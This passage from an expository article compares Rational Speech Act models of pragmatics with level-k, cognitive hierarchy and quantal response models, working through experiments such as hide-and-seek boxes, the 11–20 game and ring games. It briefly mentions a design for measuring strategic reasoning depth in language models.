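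A small example makes the loss visible. Two objects are equally likely, and each of two words fits one of them better, so that the literal listener gives 0.80 to the better match. The next speaker and listener each raise the odds of 4 to 1 to the power α, once per round between them. The listener's probability for the better match is then:

| Rounds | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
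| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |

With α at 0.9, each extra round of reasoning makes the pair understand each other less, and eventually the words carry no information. Zaslavsky and colleagues found the same contrast between 0.9 and 1.2 in a simulation with three meanings and three words. They proved that the critical value of α is 1 when there are as many words as meanings, all meanings are equally likely, words have no cost and every word fits every meaning at least slightly. G is highest when the speaker chooses words at random if α is below 1, and when each meaning has its own word if α is above 1.

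If some words are plainly false of some objects, the speaker cannot become completely random. Expected utility also never falls if the first speaker is as unpredictable as the lexicon allows. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that the problem did not appear in earlier simulations because they tended to start from speakers who were already quite unpredictable.

### The rate-distortion version

In the table, the value for the blue square approaches a limit of two thirds because, with α at 1, the model gives varied wording more weight than perfect understanding. At that limit the speaker uses all four words equally often, although she could be understood perfectly by keeping "circle" for the circle and "green" for the green square. Zaslavsky and colleagues regard this preference for random wording as a flaw and propose a variant without it.

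The variant comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how accurately a message can get through when the number of bits is limited. Its speaker and listener minimise

F = I(M; U) − α × E[V]

I(M; U) is the mutual information between meanings and utterances, or how much the speaker's words reveal about what she means. The speaker now saves on information instead of on selectiveness. The listener's equation stays the same, but the speaker's gains a factor:

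S_t(u | m) ∝ S_(t−1)(u) × exp(α × [log L_(t−1)(m | u) − C(u)])

Here t counts the rounds, and S_(t−1)(u) is how often the speaker in round t−1 uses word u across all meanings. The speaker in round t therefore favours words that are already common. This differs from a fixed penalty on rare words because the frequencies change every round.

If the first speaker in the game with the blue square picks at random among the true words, "blue" is twice as common as "circle" because it fits two objects. With α at 1, this exactly offsets "circle" being twice as informative, and the listener still gives the square a probability of 0.50. With α at 4, the probability is 0.82, compared with 0.89 in the standard model.

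The two versions differ more when one word fits everything. Zaslavsky and colleagues added the word "friend", which fits all three faces, to a game about them. With α at 0.5, the standard speaker uses all the words about equally often, which tells the listener little. The rate-distortion speaker always says "friend", which is simpler but tells the listener nothing. Both versions matched people's choices in an earlier experiment with such faces about equally well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97.

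Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design*, therefore used a computer to search for games in which the models make different predictions. In one of these, a speaker says "ball", and two trays contain a ball. The first holds only a ball and an apple, and no other tray has an apple. The second holds a ball and two other things. Standard RSA favours the second tray unless α is low, because a speaker who meant the first could have said "apple". The rate-distortion version favours the first. Of 119 people, 71 percent chose the first tray and 23 percent the second. Standard RSA was incompatible with these choices at every value of α after one or two rounds, while the rate-distortion version was compatible with them after one round at values from about 0.01 to 0.9.

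This result clearly counts against the standard equations in this game, but it supports the variant less clearly. With α that low, the speaker is hardly trying to be informative, whereas in the other experiment by Zhou and colleagues the variant fitted best with α at 2.4. People may also have used simpler reasoning, that someone naming things at random is more likely to say "ball" for a tray of two things than for a tray of three.

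### What the model claims to describe

Scontras and colleagues intend RSA as a computational-level account, not as a model of how people process language. The term comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a mind has to solve from the steps it takes to solve it. On this view, the equations define what a listener should conclude from the words, the alternatives and the prior. Scontras and colleagues therefore warn that the natural way to describe the equations, that L1 thinks about S1, who thinks about L0, can mislead.

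Goodman and Frank also write that many procedures could produce the model's answers, and that researchers should compare these procedures with evidence such as reaction times and eye movements. They draw one loose expectation about timing from the model. If a listener first notices that a speaker has broken a maxim and then repairs the interpretation, implicatures should take extra time. But in RSA, context is part of interpretation from the start, so there is less reason to expect a delay.

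There are good reasons for this caution. Exact Bayesian inference becomes unmanageable when there are many possible meanings and utterances, as Degen points out, so people must be approximating it somehow. The basic model also works with complete utterances, whereas real listeners start interpreting a sentence before it ends.

The objection is that the caution shields the model from evidence that should be used to test it. If people answer too fast for nested reasoning, or explain their choices differently, a defender can say that the model was never about their reasoning. But when the model fits well, researchers tend to take this as a sign that it captures some of that reasoning. Mayn and Demberg (2023) describe this habit in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* and urge researchers to ask participants how they reached their answers. In a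 related criticism of the model's speaker, Gatt, van Gompel and colleagues questioned in *Are we Bayesian referring expression generators?* whether people choose words by their utility. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) summarizes their criticism as a charge of excessive rationality.

RSA is still defensible as a theory of choices, because it makes exact predictions about what people will choose, and these can turn out wrong, as they did with the trays. *Summary and outlook*, a chapter of an online textbook on RSA, even calls such models "more interesting when they fail". But anyone who defends RSA this way can't also treat a good fit as evidence that people think about what others are thinking.

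Some researchers do take the rounds to represent something in the mind. Scontras and colleagues suggest that a low α or a small number of rounds might reflect limited memory or attention. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats the number of rounds as each person's budget for thinking, and shows that RSA works as an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop after any round and still give an answer. Under this interpretation, each round is a step that people carry out, so evidence about how they reach their answers can count against the model.

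## Choosing the starting point, the response rule and the model of the other person

Level-k and RSA models are the same kind of calculation but differ in their starting point, response rule and model of the other person. In level-k terms, the literal listener L0 is at level 0, the speaker S1, who responds to L0, is at level 1, and the listener L1, who responds to S1, is at level 2. The level goes up with every response, but the number in an RSA symbol goes up only once for each speaker and listener pair, so a listener called L2 would be at level 4.

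### A random starting point, and a game where it fails

Crawford and colleagues find that experiments with guessing games and similar games generally support the usual assumption that level-0 players choose at random. This assumption is much less useful when the actions differ only in their labels and some labels stand out.

Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller studied a game of this kind in the 1990s. A hider puts a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker may open one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with a probability of one quarter, so the seeker wins 25 percent of the time. In one version of the experiment, 40 percent of hiders and 45 percent of seekers chose the third box, the "central A". With choices like these, a seeker would win 32 percent of the time on average. The researchers concluded that the players were not thinking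 strategically, because strategic hiders would have seen the danger of choosing that box.

A random level 0 doesn't help explain this. If the other player is equally likely to choose any box, all four boxes are equally good, so a level 1 player has no reason to prefer one, and neither do players at higher levels.

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, proposed a level 0 that favours the boxes that stand out. They took these to be the B, because of its letter, and the two end boxes, because of their position. Level 0 hiders and seekers behave identically, and both exist only in the minds of higher types. In the version that fitted best, the ends attract level 0 more strongly than the B does. The higher levels then choose as follows, splitting evenly where several boxes are equally good:

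| Level | Estimated share | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | central A | either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | central A |
| 3 | 24% | B or either end | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | either end | B or either end |

A level 1 hider chooses the central A because a naive seeker is least likely to look there. A level 2 seeker foresees this and looks there. In the model, 35 percent of hiders (all of level 1 and half of level 2) and 44 percent of seekers (all of level 2 and half of level 3) choose the central A. Pooled over six versions of the experiment, with the roles swapped in versions where the box held a mine instead of a prize, the actual figures were about 37 and 46 percent.

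The explanation is appealing because it gives hiders and seekers the same level 0 and the same mix of levels. They differ only in what they want, yet seekers end up more attracted to the central A. But the explanation depends on a naive player being least likely to choose the central A, and Crawford and Iriberri inferred this from the layout and from what Rubinstein and his coauthors had said about it, rather than measuring it.

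### What players wrote about naive opponents

Penczynski (2015), in *Strategic Thinking*, studied what players assume about a naive opponent by having them play the hiding game in teams of two. Each member sent the other a suggested choice and one written argument for it. Both then made a final choice, and a computer picked which one counted for the team, so everyone had an incentive to argue clearly. Research assistants classified each message by its steps of reasoning and its starting point. One hider, for example, used level 1 reasoning about a seeker who is drawn to the B. The hider warned that seekers would be sure to open that box because it was distinctive, and proposed the last box instead.

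The messages contradict Crawford and Iriberri's level 0 in two ways. First, when the boxes hid a treasure, players expected naive hiders and naive seekers to behave differently. Among players who thought about the letters, an estimated 72 percent of beliefs about a naive seeker were that he would favour the B, compared with 30 percent of beliefs about a naive hider. Second, players who thought about position mostly expected a naive player to choose the middle boxes, not the ends.

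Players also took fewer steps than Crawford and Iriberri had estimated, 1.24 on average instead of 2.55, and about a quarter of them were at level 0. Part of this gap may come from how steps are counted. The belief that a naive hider avoids the B could be a response to a seeker who is drawn to it, and counting that response as a step would raise the levels. Penczynski judges that this would not close the gap entirely.

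Still, many of the messages describe one best response built on another, as level-k models assume, so they are stronger evidence against this particular starting point than against the steps that follow.

### Does one level 0 carry over to other games?

A modeller who can choose a new level 0 for every game can explain many results after the fact. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested whether a single level 0 would work for several games with the same labels. They showed 280 students rows of four or eight boxes in which one label was the odd one out, such as "love" next to "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some students played hide-and-seek. The others played a coordination game, in which both players win if they choose the same box, and a discoordination game, in which both win if they choose different ones.

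The experimenters don't have to decide what is salient, because they can infer it from the coordination game. In that game, every level copies the favourite choice of the level below, so whatever most players choose must also be level 0's favourite. With four boxes, players chose the odd item 79 percent of the time.

If level 0 also favours the odd item in the other games, only seekers choose it at level 1, only discoordination players at level 2, only hiders at level 3, and players in all three roles at level 4. So whatever the mix of levels, the odd item's share of choices, averaged over the three roles, must be at least one third. With four boxes, an allowance for errors lowers this minimum to 31 percent, but the actual average was 22 percent. With eight boxes, the predicted minimum was 28 percent and the actual average was 16 percent.

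Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also questioned how impressive the original fit was. They sorted the possible hide-and-seek results into 18 patterns, according to which box each role favoured and which role favoured its box more strongly. A plausible level-k model like Crawford and Iriberri's could have produced seven of them.

In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) replied that the test is too strict. A naive player does not work out how others will respond to their incentives, but she can still tell a matching game from a hiding game. Coordination games also tend to prompt team reasoning, in which each player looks for the rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. Team reasoning differs from level-k thinking, so Crawford sees no reason to expect a level-k model to cover both. He also objects that counting the 18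 patterns treats them all as equally likely, whereas the rival theories can produce the observed pattern only by assuming unexplained differences between hiders and seekers.

The reply about team reasoning is persuasive for the coordination game. Letting level 0 vary with the game is harder to defend. As Hargreaves Heap and colleagues object, a naive hider who avoids the B because she is hiding is already doing some of the strategic thinking that the model was supposed to explain.

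In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff measured salience directly in six ways. In the simplest, 405 people each clicked on one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A at the end of an unrelated study. The B got 38 percent of the clicks, the central A 35, the first A 21 and the last A 6. The central A was not the least salient box on any of the six measures.

This undermines the explanation of the hiding game. If the B stands out most and the last A least, level 1 hiders choose the last A, and all higher levels treat the central A and the first A alike. No mix of levels can then make the central A the clear favourite. Wolff restored the fit by letting players follow salience whenever several boxes are equally good. But the revised model still failed in a discoordination game, even when each player's own ratings of the boxes served as that player's level 0. Team reasoning can't explain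 this failure, because it applies to coordination games.

Modellers who use salience as the starting point therefore need independent evidence of what people find salient. The best-known success of this approach, in its original form, fails when checked against such evidence.

### Literal meaning and the available alternatives

In games where players can send messages, level 0 is often a sender who tells the truth or a receiver who believes what he hears. RSA models start from the same credulous receiver, L0. This starting point is easier to specify in RSA because people who share a language mostly agree on what its words mean. Modellers have much more freedom in choosing the utterances the speaker could have used.

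An example adapted from *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2015) shows how much this matters. A class has taken a test. Either all the students passed or some but not all did, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A speaker who knows the results can say "some passed" or "all passed". If L0 hears "some passed", it gives each possibility a probability of 0.50, because the statement is true in both cases.

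With α at 1 and no costs, a speaker who knows that everyone passed says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third of the time. A speaker who knows that not everyone passed can only say "some". When L1 hears "some", it therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

If the speaker can also say "some but not all passed", and this is as easy to say as the other two sentences, the inference disappears. A speaker who knows that not everyone passed now also has a more precise option, and so says plain "some" only a third of the time. This is the same rate as for a speaker who knows that everyone passed, so L1 returns to 0.50.

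Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Bergen and colleagues assume that longer utterances cost more, and in this example any extra cost partly restores the inference. If the longer phrase has a cost of 1, the probability of "not all" rises to 0.63, or to 0.93 with α at 4. An RSA modeller who leaves out an awkward alternative, or sets its cost too high, can therefore build in an implicature that the speaker's reasoning alone would not support.

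The recursion could also start from a literal speaker, who picks any true utterance at random. With only "some" and "all" available, she says "some" half the time when everyone passed. A listener who responds to her gives "not all" a probability of 0.67. This level 1 listener reasons one step less than L1 but already draws much of the inference. A researcher who finds that people understand "some" to mean "not all" therefore cannot tell how many steps they took without also knowing where they started.

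### Best responses and noisy ones

The example also shows what the response rule does. When everyone passed, S1 gives "some" a weight of 0.5^α and "all" a weight of 1. The probability that L1 gives to "not all" on hearing "some" is therefore

(1 + 0.5^α) / (1 + 2 × 0.5^α)

The first column of the table gives its values, and the other columns show what happens if the speaker and listener keep responding to each other.

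| Response rule | First pragmatic listener (L1) | Second | Third | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-max, α = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Soft-max, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Soft-max, α = 4 | 0.94 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| Exact best response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the answer from the iterated best response model, which the linguists Michael Franke and Gerhard Jäger developed around the same time as RSA. A speaker who always chooses the best word never says "some" when everyone passed, so after one round a listener who hears "some" is certain that not everyone passed. The RSA answer approaches this one as α grows.

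A small α and a shallow recursion can produce the same answer. The first listener with α at 1 and the listener at the limit with α at 0.5 both give 0.75, although the first takes one round of reasoning and the second takes infinitely many. If people settle on 0.75, an experimenter can't tell from this example alone whether they reason through few rounds or expect speakers to be careless.

The RSA listener updates a belief rather than choosing an action, but he can still be treated as a level-k player who best responds. If his action is to announce a probability for each meaning, and his payoff is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true one, his best response is to announce exactly what Bayes' rule gives him. This follows from the proof by Zaslavsky and colleagues that, for a fixed speaker, the Bayesian listener maximises expected utility. Only the speaker is therefore noisy.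 When α goes to infinity, her noise disappears, and RSA becomes a level-k model of a game with shared interests that starts from literal meaning. It still differs from the iterated best response model, where the listener has to settle on a single interpretation, so even a slight preference for one meaning becomes a definite choice.

With exact best response, the listener also can't apply Bayes' rule to an utterance the speaker would never choose. For example, "every last one passed" means the same as "all passed" but takes more effort, so a speaker who always picks the best option would never say it. A listener who heard it anyway would have to divide zero by zero, so the modeller has to add a rule for surprising utterances. Soft-max avoids this problem because it gives every true utterance some probability.

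### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists also use the soft-max rule, but usually with a different assumption about beliefs. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players respond noisily and everyone is right about how noisily the others respond. Each action a has probability

P(a) ∝ exp(λ × expected payoff of a)

where the expected payoff depends on the probabilities with which the others actually choose. The parameter λ does the same job as α. If λ is 0, everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choices approach a Nash equilibrium.

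In Levin and Zhang's Hawk and Dove game, the choice of exact level-k players alternates endlessly between Hawk and Dove from one level to the next. If players respond by soft-max with λ at 0.05, the alternation is milder. They choose Hawk 62 percent of the time at level 1, 53 percent at level 2, 60 percent at level 3 and 55 percent at level 4. The levels converge on 57 percent, which is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) because the soft-max response to everyone choosing Hawk 57 percent of the time is to do the same.

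The recursion does not always lead to a QRE, though. With λ at 0.1, there is a QRE in which players choose Hawk 60 percent of the time, but players at the first four levels choose it 73, 40, 83 and 28 percent of the time, which is further from the QRE at each level. Players would not reach this QRE by reasoning step by step, and would have to learn it or get there in some other way.

QRE does no better than ordinary equilibrium in the hiding game. If the other player is equally likely to choose any box, all boxes have the same expected payoff, and a soft-max response to equal payoffs is to choose at random. Crawford and Iriberri also tried a version in which seekers enjoy choosing salient boxes and hiders dislike it to the same degree. This version explains why both roles favour the central A, but it predicts that hiders favour it more, when in fact seekers did.

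A third approach keeps noisy responses but drops the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) describes the noisy introspection model of Goeree and Holt (2004) as a QRE-like model with downward-looking beliefs, in which players underestimate how well others respond.

### One level lower, or a mixture

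Like level-k players, RSA speakers and listeners are certain about whom they face. S1 assumes she is talking to L0, and L1 assumes he is listening to S1. Unlike level-k, the standard RSA model has only one type of speaker, S1, and one type of listener, L1. The listener is therefore right about the speaker, and only the speaker is mistaken, because she assumes her listener is literal. In a level-k population with several levels, everyone is wrong about most of the people they meet.

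In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the lower types rather than all of one type, and an RSA modeller can do the same. In the test example, suppose the listener thinks half of all speakers are literal and pick any true utterance at random, while the other half are S1 with α at 4. When everyone passed, the literal speakers say "some" half the time and the S1 speakers only 6 percent of the time, which averages to 28 percent. This lowers the listener's probability of "not all" from 0.94 to 0.78. A person who draws a weak inference may therefore have reasoned as far as L1 but believe that some speakers are literal.

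Rogers and colleagues show that QRE and the cognitive hierarchy model belong to one family. In their truncated version of QRE, players differ in λ, which they treat as a measure of skill. Each player knows the correct proportions of less skilled players up to some limit but cannot imagine anyone above that limit. Without the limit, beliefs are correct and the model is a QRE with players of varying skill. If everybody except a group who choose at random is perfectly responsive, the truncated model becomes the cognitive hierarchy model.

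Besides overconfidence, they give two reasons why someone might consider only players who reason less deeply than she does. If she could work out what a better player would do, she would generally want to do it herself, and so would become a better player. Each additional type also takes more effort to think about, while the benefit of including it is likely to shrink.

### A limit on reasoning, or a belief about other people

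Liu's 2024 paper showed that choices alone cannot reveal whether someone stopped reasoning because of her ability or her beliefs about others. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, by Liu and Gabriel Ziegler, therefore gives each player two separate numbers. Her level k determines what she believes about the other player's level, and n is the number of rounds of reasoning about rationality that she carries out.

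Liu and Ziegler prove that a player has to reason for at least k rounds to make the choice that the classic model assigns to level k. If she reasons for only n rounds, with n smaller than k, the model predicts only that her choice is n-rationalizable, and the cognitive hierarchy version predicts even less. But n can be much larger than k without changing the predicted choice, so a level 2 choice sets a minimum on how far someone reasoned but no maximum. Experimenters can therefore interpret an estimated distribution of levels as a distribution of beliefs about opponents, without assuming that anyone has reached the limit of their ability.

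They also find that a level-k model predicts very little if the modeller assumes only that each player believes the other is at some lower level. Once they allow for every possible level 0, a player at any level, however high, may choose any action that is a best response to some belief. By the same logic, a level 5 player in the large-group guessing game could write down 60, because she might think that everyone else is at level 0 and that level 0 players average 90. A precise prediction therefore needs a specific level 0, and the disputes over the hiding game show how hard that can be to justify.

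The main models make the three choices as follows.

| Model | Starting point | Response rule | Model of the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | Random, salient or truthful level 0 | Best response, often with added errors | Exactly one level lower |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Usually random | Best response | Mixture of all lower levels |
| Quantal response equilibrium | None | Soft-max | Correct |
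| Noisy introspection | Random | Soft-max | Less responsive than oneself |
| Iterated best response | Literal meaning | Best response | Exactly one level lower |
| Standard RSA | Literal meaning | Soft-max speaker, Bayesian listener | One step lower, with the same depth for everyone |

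## Designing games that show how many steps people take

Experimenters usually have only a person's choice from which to infer how many steps the person reasoned. Players at different levels may make the same choice, and so may someone who guesses or reasons in another way.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) explains how players at different levels can make the same move in a negotiation game used to measure strategic reasoning in language models. In a simplified version, two players divide a pool of items. Each claims a bundle, and neither gets anything if their combined claims exceed the pool. Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and a level 0 player claims two books and one hat. The best response is to claim everything that is left, so a level 1 player claims one book and one hat. A level 2 player responds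 to that by claiming two books and one hat, the same as level 0. The pattern repeats at higher levels, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0, or level 3 from level 1, by their claims.

Zhang and Sarkar turn this into a formal condition. If a(k) is the choice of a level k player, a game can reveal levels up to K only if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

This condition is called level-K distinguishability. In a game with finitely many actions, K has a limit because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for showing how many steps people take, since someone can choose a(k) without taking k steps.

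Crawford and colleagues report in their survey that experiments usually find people take one to three steps. How well each design excludes other explanations determines whether this result describes people in general or only the games they played.

### Guessing games

Nagel's guessing game meets the condition, because a level k player guesses 50 × p^k, which is different at every level. Her players' first guesses bunched near these values for levels 1 to 3, and the bunches moved when she changed the target. No player started at the equilibrium. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) take the bunching as evidence that people reason in discrete steps and differ in how many they take.

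It is less clear what the steps consist of. When the target is two thirds of the average, a player who guesses 22 may be at level 2. Or she may have ruled out every guess above 67 as pointless, assumed the others would choose at random from the remaining numbers, and taken two thirds of the resulting average of 33. This method gives the same answers as level-k whenever p is below 1, because k − 1 rounds of deletion followed by a best response to random play lead to 50 × p^k. A cognitive hierarchy player who takes five steps, with τ at 1.5, guesses 22.5. Some people who pick a number at random will also land near 22.

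One way to narrow this down is to ask people how they chose. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) cites a study of newspaper and laboratory guessing games by Antoni Bosch-Domènech and his coauthors (2002) as an early use of players' explanations. Another way is to have the same person play many games in which the rival methods give different answers.

### Sixteen guessing games for two players

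Costa-Gomes and Crawford took the second approach. Each of their subjects played 16 guessing games, with a new partner each time and without learning the results. Each player guessed a number within her own limits and earned more the closer it was to her own target multiplied by her partner's guess. The limits and targets varied from game to game and often differed between the two players.

Suppose Anna's limits are 100 and 500 and her target is 0.7, while her partner's limits are 300 and 900 and his target is 1.3. At level 1, she expects him to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. At level 2, she thinks he expects her to guess 300 on average and will therefore guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273. If she instead deletes his dominated guesses first, the remaining range is 300 to 650, with a midpoint of 475, so she guesses 0.7 × 475 = 332.5.

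| Anna's method | Her guess |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 420 |
| Level 2 | 273 |
| Level 3 | 382 |
| One round of deletion, then a best response to random play | 332.5 |
| Equilibrium | 210 |

Every game allows at least 200 different whole-number guesses, so a person is very unlikely to match the same method repeatedly by chance. Of 88 students, 43 matched one method to within 0.5 in at least seven games. Twenty of them matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched equilibrium. Nobody matched a deletion method this closely, which suggests that the bunches in Nagel's data come from level-k reasoning rather than from deletion.

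For 71 of the students, the computer hid the limits and targets until the student looked them up, so their searches give separate evidence about the method they used. To work out 420, Anna needs her partner's limits and her own target. To work out 273, she also needs her own limits and her partner's target. A student who never looks at those numbers is probably not at level 2, whatever she guesses. The searches alone identified the method of only some students, but combined with the guesses, they let Costa-Gomes and Crawford classify 55 of the 88. They put 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2 and one at level 3. Ten others followed equilibrium, and one responded to what the other students actually did.

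That leaves 33 students, more than a third, without a reliable classification. Most of the 45 who did not closely match any method still avoided dominated guesses much more often than random guessers would, so they were probably following some sensible method. Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked whether their list lacked an important method by treating each student's 16 guesses as a method and testing whether it described other students better than the listed methods did. They found no sizeable group that shared a missing method.

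### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein designed a game to make level-k reasoning as easy as possible, in case the low levels in earlier experiments were due to difficult games. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other player gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who doesn't think about the other player will ask for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9.

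Choices at low levels hardly depend on exactly what a player believes. Asking for 19 is also the best response to someone who chooses at random. A player who expects the other to ask for 19 with probability q, and otherwise for 20, should ask for 18 if 18 + 20q > 19 + 20(1 − q), or q > 0.525. In the guessing game, by contrast, a little doubt about the others' level changes the best guess.

Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They also tried two variants. In the first, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the second, every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so going down another step costs nothing.

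| Request | Level | Equilibrium, basic game | Basic game (108 players) | Bonus possible at 20 (72 players) | Flat cost (53 players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 3% | 8% |

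In the basic game, 74 percent of players asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein then asked the players, without prior warning, to explain their choices. Almost all of those who asked for 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77 percent of those who asked for 17. Players who asked for smaller amounts often said they had guessed. Only one person explained a request of 16 as four steps of reasoning, and nobody described more.

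The flat-cost variant shows that people don't stop at three steps just to avoid giving up more shekels. In both variants, players took fewer steps than in the basic game, and most of the shift was from 17 to 19. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that when 20 looks more attractive, people expect others to choose it and respond to that choice. They infer that people stop at three steps because people don't believe others take more than two. They connect this with psychological evidence that most people lose track of sentences like "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks...". The inference is plausible, but the players reported few beliefs beyond the one they responded to.

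### High requests without deep reasoning

Someone might ask for 19 in the 11–20 game because it costs only one shekel to try for the bonus. In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) separated this motive from level-k reasoning by placing the amounts in a row of ten boxes. The bonus went to a player who chose the box immediately to the left of the other player's. The rightmost box always held 20. In one version, the other boxes ran from 19 at the far left down to 11, next to the 20. Level 1 players should choose 11 in this version, and only a level 9 player should choose 19.

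Many people chose 19 anyway, which is reasonable for someone unsure what the other player will do. Choosing 19 pays better than choosing 20 if the chance of winning the bonus is above 5 percent, whereas choosing 11 requires a chance above 45 percent. Only 27 percent of choices in this version were 20, so the level 1 choice of 11 would have earned 16.4 on average. Goeree and colleagues also asked each of their 144 players to predict how the 23 others in the session would choose. Only 14 of the 432 predictions put everyone in the same box, as a strict level-k player would.

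This weakens the case for reading levels directly from requests, but it does not explain the requests that the students in Tel Aviv made. Noisy responses by players with correct beliefs cannot explain them either. Since 32 percent of those students asked for 17, a request of 16 would have earned 22.4 on average, more than a request of 18 or 19, yet only 6 percent asked for 16.

In *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, Choo and Kaplan (2014) tested the design by changing the size of the steps. Students at the University of Exeter could request between £11 and £20. In one version, they could request any multiple of 50 pence and received a bonus for asking for 50 pence or £1 less than the other player. In another, they could request any multiple of 25 pence and received a bonus for asking for up to £1 less. These changes leave the equilibrium essentially the same, but level 1 players should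 now ask for £19.50 and £19.75, respectively, instead of £19.

If requests reveal levels, similar students should show similar levels in each version. In the first year's class, 73 percent appeared to be at levels 1 to 3 with steps of £1, but only 41 percent with steps of 50 pence. In the next year's class, the share was 40 percent with steps of 50 pence and 7 percent with steps of 25 pence. A quarter of the students in the 25-pence version asked for £19, the level-4 request under strict level-k reasoning. They seem more likely to have been drawn to a round number, or to have wanted to undercut several possible requests at once.

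Choo and Kaplan then let players at each level respond noisily and expect noise from lower levels. A cognitive hierarchy model with this noise gave similar shares of players at each level across the versions of the game played by the same class, while a noisy level-k model did so in only one of the two classes. *Are Behaviours in the "11-20" Game Well Explained by the level-k Model?* (2014), a later version of the paper, concludes that noisy models in which players differ in level support Arad and Rubinstein's interpretation after all. But adding noise changes the estimated depth of reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy estimates in the paper's first version put the average number of steps between 3.1 and 4.1, while Arad and Rubinstein estimated 2.36 for their own data without noise.

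### Ring games

The designs so far all depend on an assumption about level 0. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) largely avoids this assumption by comparing a person's choices in two games that differ only in someone else's payoffs.

A two-player example from Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, shows the idea. Player 1 has a dominant action, which is a in the first game and c in the second. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games:

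| Player 2's action | Player 1 chooses a | Player 1 chooses b | Player 1 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| b | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| c | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Player 2 is sure that Player 1 is rational, he expects her to choose a in the first game and c in the second, so he chooses a and then b. If he thinks that she pays no attention to her payoffs, he has no reason to expect her to behave differently in the second game, so he makes the same choice twice. This is true whatever he expects her to do, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify his expectation.

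Kneeland extended this to two games with four players in a ring, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. Only the last player has a dominant action, and only that player's payoffs change between the games. A subject in the last position needs only to be rational to respond to the change. A subject one position earlier must also believe that the last player is rational, and each position further back requires one more level of belief. Every subject made eight choices, one in each position of each game.

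| Order of rationality | What the subject's choices reflect | Share at exactly this order | Share at this order or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No consistent response to own payoffs | 7% | 100% |
| 1 | Rational | 22% | 93% |
| 2 | Also believes others are rational | 27% | 71% |
| 3 | Also believes others believe this | 22% | 44% |
| 4 or higher | At least one belief further | 22% | 22% |

A level k player has at least order k, so the two scales are roughly comparable. Kneeland's subjects reasoned further than people in most guessing games, with 44 percent at order 3 or higher. Part of the difference may come from the method, since anyone who plays the equilibrium in a ring game counts as order 4, however they found it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford classify such players separately.

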